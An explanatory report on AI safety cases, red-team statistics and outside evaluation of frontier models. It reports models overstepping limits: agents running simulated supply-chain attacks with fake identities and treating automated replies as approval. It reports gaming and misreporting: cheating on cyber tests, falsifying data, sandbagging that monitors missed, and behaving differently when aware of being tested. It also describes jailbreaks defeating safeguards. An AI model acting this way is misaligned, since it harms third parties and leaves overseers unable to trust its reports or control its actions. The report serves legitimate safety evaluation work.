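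Experts on the threat estimate how many novices attempt to cause the harm each year (a), how much damage a successful attempt does (D) and how long novices persist before giving up. They also estimate N(t), a novice's chance of success after time t without the assistant. Tests of the assistant's abilities help them estimate P(t), the same chance when the novice uses the assistant without its safeguards.

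The red team's results determine how far safeguards slow a novice down. Suppose that a novice with the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, and that getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. The chance of success with the protected assistant, S(t), then satisfies:

S(r/Q + E(r)) = P(r/Q)

With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. For example, someone who makes five requests a day needs 30 days to make 150. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. If half of all novices would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, the safeguards have removed much of the risk without making any single request impossible.

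The added risk is the difference between the two success curves, averaged over how long novices persist and multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

added risk = a × D × ∫ [S(t) − N(t)] f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of the time novices put in. The paper's formula for risk without an assistant uses P(t), apparently by mistake, since the accompanying definitions imply N(t).

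The model assumes that attempts are independent, that a fixed number occur each year, and that anyone who spends less than two weeks on an attempt will fail. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its figures so that the errors overstate the risk.

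### A calculation with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how such a model produces a pass or a fail. Suppose that 200 people a year try to use an AI model for a serious cyberattack and 5% of them, or 10 people, get past the safeguards. One in 1,000 of those who get past causes $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is 10 × 1/1,000 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. If the developer has set its limit at $20 million, the safeguards pass.

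Now suppose someone publishes a new bypass and the share who get past the safeguards rises from 5% to 40%. That makes 80 people a year, and the expected harm rises to $80 million. The model now fails, although the model, its safeguards and the limit haven't changed. The result changes from pass to fail when the share reaches 10%.

| Input | Invented value | Where the value would come from |
|---|---|---|
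| People who try each year | 200 | Mostly guessed by experts on the threat |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | Measured with a red team, then extended to real attackers |
| Chance that one of them succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | Partly informed by tests of the model's abilities, but largely guessed |
| Damage from one success | $1 billion | Estimated by experts |
| Limit on expected harm | $20 million a year | Chosen by whoever decides how much risk is acceptable |

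Only the share of people who get past the safeguards comes mainly from a safeguard test. Researchers could measure the chance of success better than they usually do by comparing what people can achieve with and without a model. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that existing studies of this kind, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that weren't comparable. Researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real task, and success at a substitute may not predict success at building a weapon or carrying out an attack.

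The choice of limit affects the result as much as any measurement does. An expected harm of $10 million a year here means roughly a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster, rather than $10 million of damage every year. Buhl and colleagues give a sample limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the invented cyberattack also killed 1,000 people, the model would comfortably pass the $20 million limit, but its risk would be 100,000 times this one.

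A single limit can also make developers complacent once they meet it. Buhl and colleagues describe an alternative common in other industries, which adds a middle range between acceptable and unacceptable risk where a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer with an expected harm of $10 million would still have to add a cheap safeguard that cut it to $5 million, even though $10 million was already below the level that would require withholding the model.

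### What zero failures prove

When a safeguard blocks every attempt in a test, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the safeguard fails with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, the clean result is good evidence against a failure rate as high as p. Setting the chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n.

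After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the safeguard's failure rate is about 1%. A safeguard that fails in 1% of attempts would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials with no failures.

In the invented cyber example, the 5% was a share of people, so each tester counts as one trial. If the developer hired 20 testers and none got past the safeguards, it could rule out only failure rates above about 14%. At 14%, the expected harm would be $28 million, which exceeds the limit. To rule out a failure rate of 10%, the developer would need 29 testers who all failed, and even that calculation assumes the testers are at least as capable as the people who will attack the released model.

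The trials must also be independent. If 300 prompts are slight variations on 10 jailbreaks, and the safeguard treats all variations of a jailbreak alike, the developer effectively has about 10 trials, and the bound is about 26%. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the test. A classifier could stop 300 English requests and fail on the first one in another language, and thousands more English requests would not reveal the problem. The bound becomes weaker still if the developer repaired the safeguard using the same prompts, because of the selection effect.

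Vaccaro and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in experiments on whether a model makes people more dangerous. A study may find no statistically significant difference between people with and without the model only because it had too few participants. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They also want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

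### When the developer has to decide again

A pass in the example safety case holds only while the estimated risk stays below the threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues give their imagined developer three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available, and corrects the problem within a month if an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T. The correction might be a better classifier or, in an extreme case, less access to the assistant. The developer can restrict access because it runs the assistant on its own computers. It couldn't do so after publishing the model's weights, and their argument excludes such releases.

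The month is an arbitrary figure, as the paper points out, and whether it is short enough depends on how fast an attacker can do harm. In a simulated release where every safeguard suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that reacted within a month would have had time to spare. But the three months came from example settings. The simulation also kept the number and timing of attempts the same after the new jailbreak, although news of an easy bypass might well attract more people.

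In the invented cyber example, if the risk jumps as soon as the bypass appears and the repair takes one month, the year has one month at a rate of $80 million a year and eleven months at $10 million. The expected harm for the year is then about $16 million. If the repair takes two months, it is about $22 million. The developer in the paper has to meet a stricter test, which compares the current yearly rate with the limit. A jump to $80 million would exceed the limit immediately, even if the developer repaired the safeguard the next day.

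The cyber requirement is therefore a hard case for this method. Clymer and colleagues had in mind projects that take many requests over days or weeks, and some of their evidence concerns novices developing pathogens. They concede that the argument is difficult to make when someone can do great harm with a few requests, and they leave open the problem of threats that develop too fast for a developer to react. A working attack on widely used software could be such a threat. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards were strong enough from the start, because a later repair might come after the damage.

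### Guesses, stronger attackers and false precision

Several inputs to the uplift model are guesses, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the number of people who try, their chance of success and the damage could each be three times higher or lower than the invented figures, the expected harm could be anywhere from about $370,000 to $270 million. Measuring the safeguards more accurately would hardly narrow that range.

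Clymer and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can allow for uncertainty by choosing cautious values. They also acknowledge that a model built entirely from pessimistic guesses would keep raising false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. In the invented example, making three inputs three times worse would cause safeguards that might be adequate to fail.

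Their reply is persuasive up to a point. A developer that refuses to estimate the number of attackers still relies on some belief about that number when it releases an AI model, and writing the estimate down lets critics challenge it. The risk model is probably most useful for finding out which beliefs matter. For instance, if a developer finds that its decision changes when 10% of attackers get through, it can check whether its tests can distinguish 5% from 10%. The risk model is much less reliable as a prediction that the harm will be $10 million.

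Another objection is that a red team may be weaker than future attackers. A company can hire perhaps dozens of testers for a few months, while a released model may face many thousands of people for years, with new techniques and better AI tools. Clymer and colleagues respond by limiting their claim to novice attackers and giving the testers several advantages over them. The developer hires people with proven skill at getting past safeguards, pays them well for success and excludes anyone who would profit from the release, such as employees with shares. Testers also get at least the information and resources a novice would have, including money to buy jailbreaks on black markets.

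These precautions make it plausible that the average tester is better than the average novice. But novices can copy a jailbreak published by one exceptional attacker, so it may be more important to compare the red team with the best attacker willing to share. This is why the paper recommends that the red team continue working after release and watch for published attacks. Even then, the argument doesn't cover skilled criminals or governments, so a developer worried about them needs a different argument.

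The tests also rely on the assistant behaving the same way for customers as for testers. The paper considers it unlikely that a model would hide a willingness to help with the attack, partly because language models did not then seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence dates from 2025, and a developer would need to check it again for each more capable model.

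Precise numbers can make weak arguments look strong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), researchers used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate how likely various doubts about a cyber misuse safety case were to be justified. All but one of the doubts came out as highly likely, and the researchers rounded the figures to avoid suggesting too much confidence. Repeated estimates were consistent, but that doesn't show they were accurate, since the same model may make the same mistake every time. The researchers expected further work to resolve most of the doubts, and planned to use the estimates to decide which to address first. That seems a better use for such numbers than deciding whether to release a model.

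### The wider dispute over safety cases

Supporters value safety cases partly because they force developers to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Buhl and colleagues argue that this helps reviewers find gaps and disagree more clearly. It also lets a developer see which conclusions may no longer hold when a safeguard stops working. Because a safety case doesn't prescribe particular tests, developers can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas detailed rules might lock them into outdated ones. The extra documentation costs money, but only a few well-funded companies build the most capable models.

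Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective at making systems safer, but that little empirical research confirms this. Critics in established industries say that safety cases can create a false sense of security, because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. A regulator that judges each case individually may also be less consistent than one that checks whether a company has followed a rule.

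Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", in which a safety case is used to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases risks this because so much of it focuses on testing a finished model. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because none crashed during testing. In their view, a proper safety case would start before development and cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data, so it could also inform decisions about training runs.

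They also want developers to record every hazard, what the company did about it and what risk remains. A named risk owner then has to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. For the cyber requirement, this record would show who decided that $10 million of expected harm was tolerable, and whether that person turned down a safeguard that would have lowered it.

Their criticism applies only partly to the example for misuse safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a continuing process and devote much of their argument to what happens after release. But they take the dangerous assistant as given and ask only whether the safeguards around it are sufficient. They also adapt a tool from safety engineering to a security problem. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate, and that moving from one to the other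 is difficult in practice. Unlike a worn valve in a nuclear plant, a person trying to misuse an AI model may look for the weakest point in the safety case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose objections Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks writing safety cases could damage researchers' judgement and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. The danger is real, because people whose job is to argue that a model is safe have a reason to stop investigating once their argument is convincing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. A developer could also reduce the danger by having one team write the case and another try to refute it, a kind of division that Buhl and colleagues recommend.

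The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that nobody yet knows the best way to write safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Buhl and colleagues advised developers in 2024 to start writing them anyway, since practice would improve the methods, but warned decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust. They also concluded that a developer should not deploy a model that is dangerous enough to need a safety case if nobody can write an adequate one.

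## Testing the system that will be released

A developer that tests the wrong system may learn little about the release, even with a sensible pass mark. Engineers often test a model without its classifier, or with fewer tools than customers will have. Those tests are useful, but a safety claim about a product needs evidence from that product, or from a version similar enough that the differences don't affect the claim.

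### What makes a test realistic

The model tested should be the final version. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, which can change what it can do and what it refuses. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra. Testing a near-final version is a reasonable compromise if the developer reruns any tests that later changes could affect.

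Developers should test the safeguards customers will encounter, which may differ between products. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for signs that its Astra model is acting outside the user's instructions. In ChatGPT, the monitor can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI doesn't use it in one of its older interfaces for software developers. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the work. A test in ChatGPT therefore wouldn't show how well OpenAI could stop the model elsewhere.

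Testers also need the tools that users will have, because each tool gives attackers another way to attack the system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Its experts found two security flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time. Testers who examined only the model, or only the software around it, would probably have missed this attack.

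Finally, testers should state how much time, money, computing power and inside information the attacker has. Four private firms attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it reduces the model's skill. A jailbroken model may answer every question, but badly. The result is encouraging because the firms knew more than an ordinary attacker would. But OpenAI's account of their work gives no hours or costs, so a reader can't tell whether the result is evidence that the safeguards can resist days of effort or months of it.

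OpenAI was more specific about its own automated attacks, estimating that one part of them used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. This estimate counts only the computing power used to run the model under attack.

### Switching the safeguards off

To find out how well a product is protected, testers have to attack it with all its safeguards on. They switch the safeguards off when they want to find out what the model can do, because if a classifier blocks a hacking task, the result doesn't show whether the model could have completed it. OpenAI gives this as the AI Security Institute's reason for disabling the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol in a cyber test. During that test, the model also took unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network.

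The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. With its standard protections, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw can be used. Daybreak Blue, a less restricted version for approved security workers, completed 92%. The 92% is much closer to a measure of Astra's ability. The 2.4% shows that the standard version rarely helps with such requests, but not how often it would help someone trying to get past the safeguards.

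Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits, came from the less restricted version of the model. To test the safeguards, OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks on the protected version, and none produced an exploit that counted on the same benchmark. This is direct evidence that the safeguards work, but only against known attacks. OpenAI also searched for new attacks and found some that worked.

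SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra both ways. With the classifiers off, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of virology troubleshooting. With safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging the risk from the remaining 17% requires examining the answers themselves, because some may be much more dangerous than others.

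The AI Security Institute also tested both the abilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The institute's experts had also defeated its safeguards with a universal jailbreak. Together, these results are more worrying than either would be alone, because skilled testers could get past the safeguards of a capable model.

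It is unclear whether the institute could test a repaired version before GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI's account of the test describes the jailbreak but doesn't mention a repair or a second attempt by the institute. The result is therefore evidence about the version the experts broke. Customers may have received a better-protected product if OpenAI changed the safeguards before launch, but this test can't show that they did.

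### How budgets and harnesses change the score

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, it raised the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI concludes that testers should describe such a score as what the model achieved within that token limit, not as the most it can do.

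A later test shows how much the token limit can matter. The institute spent five months building a range called Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped a run of that length less than a seventh of the way through, and the institute might have concluded that its range was secure.

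OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If a model completes an attack in only 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, the average cost of a success is $400, which many criminals could afford.

The harness can have a similar effect. On OpenAI's own ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as a task gets longer. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, because many users will use them that way.

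Giving testers more resources doesn't always improve a safeguard test. If a developer claims only that its safeguards stop amateurs, a successful attack by experts who had months to work on it doesn't disprove the claim.

Zero Energy also shows that one test can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice the attack and respond. The institute switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems too easily. But the models might have performed better with a better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper.

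The safeguards were off throughout, so the test did not measure how well they work. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's explanation that a real attacker would face safeguards and monitoring, need a way into the network, and have to avoid or outpace its defenders. The result is good evidence that these models can break into a well-protected simulated network by themselves, but much weaker evidence that a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account could use them to break into a company's network.

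### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. The institute switched off the cyber classifiers and gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated all tool output, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

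*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

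The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI's system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. The 12% differs from the 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of runs. Neither is a fixed rate at which Astra misbehaves.

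Astra often asked for permission before it acted, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated. A real user might have refused. But many people leave AI agents to work unattended, so an agent that proceeds without a proper answer could cause harm in ordinary use.

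The institute removed the classifiers for this test, so the 29.2% result doesn't show how often the released product would carry out such attacks. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's standard safeguards, which were built to block this behaviour, would succeed. To find out, someone would have to run the same exercises with the full set of protections and record how many attacks they stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the model, and the company admits that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

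The result still matters for the release, because OpenAI considers Astra's own good behaviour the main protection against unauthorised actions and the monitor an additional layer. Testing Astra without the additional layers is a fair way to examine its own behaviour, and this test found a weakness there.

According to the institute, the main limitation of its test is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions, and Astra could make the same mistake.

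### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it can pass every evaluation and still be unsafe. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

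Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows how a good result can be hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its honesty in 52% of these samples, and in 0% of the counterfactual samples used for comparison.

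GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it suspected a trap, or it might have done so anyway. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Without the review of its reasoning, readers would have seen only a nearly perfect result.

The problem had grown by the time Apollo tested Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples showed awareness. At the next highest, 41.1% did, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

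OpenAI's honeypot test has similar limits. A honeypot is a tempting target that testers plant to see whether anyone attacks it. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It then placed another flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where the model wasn't supposed to go. OpenAI developed the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

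According to OpenAI's announcement on 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the honeypot in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a slightly updated version of the test gave 59.6%. OpenAI ran the test without active cyber safeguards and warns that the figures do not describe normal use. It says it did not build training exercises to imitate the honeypot, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

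In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong points out that Astra's advantage is much smaller in realistic work. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, with the instructions that users get by default, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3% for Astra, a much smaller drop than the honeypot's, which was from 56% to zero. The critic suspects that OpenAI fixed the particular failures it knew about and left the underlying problem in place.

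The critic overstates part of the case by saying minor misbehaviour in another test was almost equally common in both models, when Astra's rate was about 30% lower. A smaller gain in realistic settings also doesn't establish what caused the difference, but it is still a good reason not to treat the honeypot result as typical of Astra's behaviour.

OpenAI clarified some of these limits on 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's system card. Besides its caution about tests with zero failures, it added that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also identified which tests it built after training and explained how the honeypot related to the Hugging Face attack. The honeypot covers only two planted services during unusually hard tasks, so it provides little evidence about anything else.

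Another change that day concerned how OpenAI measures a model's thoughts about being graded or watched. The company emphasised that it counts only thoughts that appear in the model's written reasoning. This limit matters for Astra because it can control what it writes there much better than earlier models could. If Astra doesn't mention a test in its reasoning, it may still have noticed it.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then showed another model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. The model picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50%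 would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the honeypot result, although tasks from OpenAI's own staff may differ from what the public asks for.

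The AI Security Institute has also built a tool that imitates real working environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulations of an AI company to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. They examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use, as well as whether they tended to, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

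### Checking whether a result is valid

OpenAI recommends that evaluators check every assessment for five problems. The same problem can affect tests of ability and tests of safeguards differently.

| Problem | Effect on a test of ability | Effect on a test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model has seen the tasks or answers | The model looks too capable | The protection looks too strong if developers trained it on the test attacks |
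| Refusals | The model looks too weak | Refusals are part of what testers want to measure, but they must distinguish them from failed attempts |
| Broken tasks | The model usually looks too weak, but may look too capable if a mistake makes the task easier | The protection looks too strong if nobody could have completed the harmful task |
| Cheating | The model looks too capable | The protection may look too weak if a harmless shortcut counts as a successful attack |
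| Deliberate underperformance | The model looks too weak | The protection looks too strong if the model hides its willingness to help |

Evaluators can avoid contamination most easily by using private or newly written tasks. For Astra's evaluation, OpenAI added a benchmark that uses 19 privately developed programs, which the model is unlikely to have seen. When evaluators have to use public tasks, they can check whether the model knows details of a task before it starts work.

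The way a test counts refusals can determine whether a model scores above or below a warning level. In a 60-question test of practical knowledge about creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But Astra had refused many of the questions. OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct, which gave a cautious upper estimate of 90%. SecureBio's method, which leaves out refused questions, would give about 86% on OpenAI's figures. Both methods put Astra above the warning level, so reporting only the first score would have been misleading.

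Broken tasks can also make a target too easy. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and Astra succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI had Astra try again on the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Because OpenAI reported both attempts, readers can see that the mistake didn't change the main conclusion.

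Models cheat often enough that testers should expect it. The AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cyber test runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to examine a model's actions as well as its own account of them.

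METR excluded such runs when it cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. The runs are still useful evidence, because they show what the model may do when an honest solution is difficult. A developer that leaves them out of the ability score should consider them when it assesses the model's behaviour.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is becoming harder to detect. OpenAI instructed two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that searched their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show that Astra would sandbag of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag covertly.

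## Third-party assessors and their independence

Checking a test for cheating, broken tasks or sandbagging takes judgement, and a developer with a launch date has reasons to be lenient. Developers therefore also use third-party assessors, which are outside organisations that test a system or review the developer's evidence. These assessors may not be very independent, because they usually need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and many also receive money from the developer.

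### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

| Function | What the assessor receives | What the assessor does | What the assessor delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The developer's test designs, results and reasoning, plus a near-identical model if it is going to rerun tests | Repeats selected tests, reviews the methods, or checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion | A judgement on the developer's own work, often with recommended changes |
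| Robustness | A representative version of the model, with its safeguards on for attack tests, and sometimes a version with fewer safeguards | Tests the model by its own methods, or attacks the safeguards | New evidence about risks and weaknesses |
| Supplementation | Enough information about the system to design a suitable test | Designs or helps run tests where the developer lacks expertise or staff | Tests, results and advice for the developer's own assessment |

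An assessor doing confirmation works within the developer's approach. If a model scored just below a danger threshold, the assessor might rerun that test with the same prompts and scoring. According to the forum, reruns often reveal mistakes in the original software, or show that slightly rewording the prompt changes the score. An assessor who only reads the documents won't find those errors, but may notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon.

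OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a third-party review of an experiment on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model further to find out whether a malicious actor could raise it to the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the final experiment, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. The assessors still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiment properly.

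METR has done similar work for Anthropic. In 2025, for a pilot review of one of the company's risk reports, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Readers can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public material, including an internal survey of how staff used the company's models. It also notes that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

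When testing robustness, the assessor uses its own methods. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer can learn more from such a test than from repeating its own, because the assessor may think of attacks that the developer's engineers overlooked. The forum warns that few people have the necessary skills, and that attackers may discover the most dangerous methods only after release.

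In supplementation, outside experts contribute to a developer's own assessment, much as consultants would. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology experts to try scenarios of their own on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI used the scores in its assessment.

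### Which of these can check a release

Adversarial testing, which the forum includes under robustness, is the most direct check on a release that depends on safeguards. The assessor attacks the complete system and measures how much effort it takes to defeat. Confirmation can also serve as a check if the assessor finishes before the developer decides whether to release, because the assessor may find that the results don't support the safety claim. Supplementation is the weakest check of the three, since the developer commissions the work for its own use and usually draws the conclusion itself.

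Even a careful review can come too late to affect a release. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. A review on that schedule can influence later decisions, but it can't prevent the company from releasing a model in the meantime.

The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessments to complement but not replace a company's internal processes, and OpenAI describes such assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its decisions. A developer can therefore commission a rigorous outside test, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway if its own rules allow it.

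An assessor with no conflicts of interest would still face the scientific limits of evaluations, though it would have less reason to play them down. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex.

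### Choosing and paying the assessor

Developers normally choose who assesses them, so they can pick a lenient assessor or not invite a critical one back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The article also covers METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had partly shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

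The assessors were concerned that if they embarrassed OpenAI too much, other developers might keep their next incident to themselves, and the public would learn less. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone to create this concern. The concern was reasonable, but an independent assessor shouldn't need to have it. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as a "lopsided power dynamic", made worse by the lack of uniform rules.

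Researchers who test a model without an invitation may lose access or face legal threats, according to earlier work cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The earlier work also called for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

Using several assessors helps because one may notice what another misses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its diverse engagement with external testers. However, a developer can use many assessors and still strictly control each of them.

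Assessors' need for money can also compromise their independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors, either with direct payment or with free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, which removes the crudest conflict of interest, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. Assessors that decline payment still depend on the company for access and have to find funds elsewhere.

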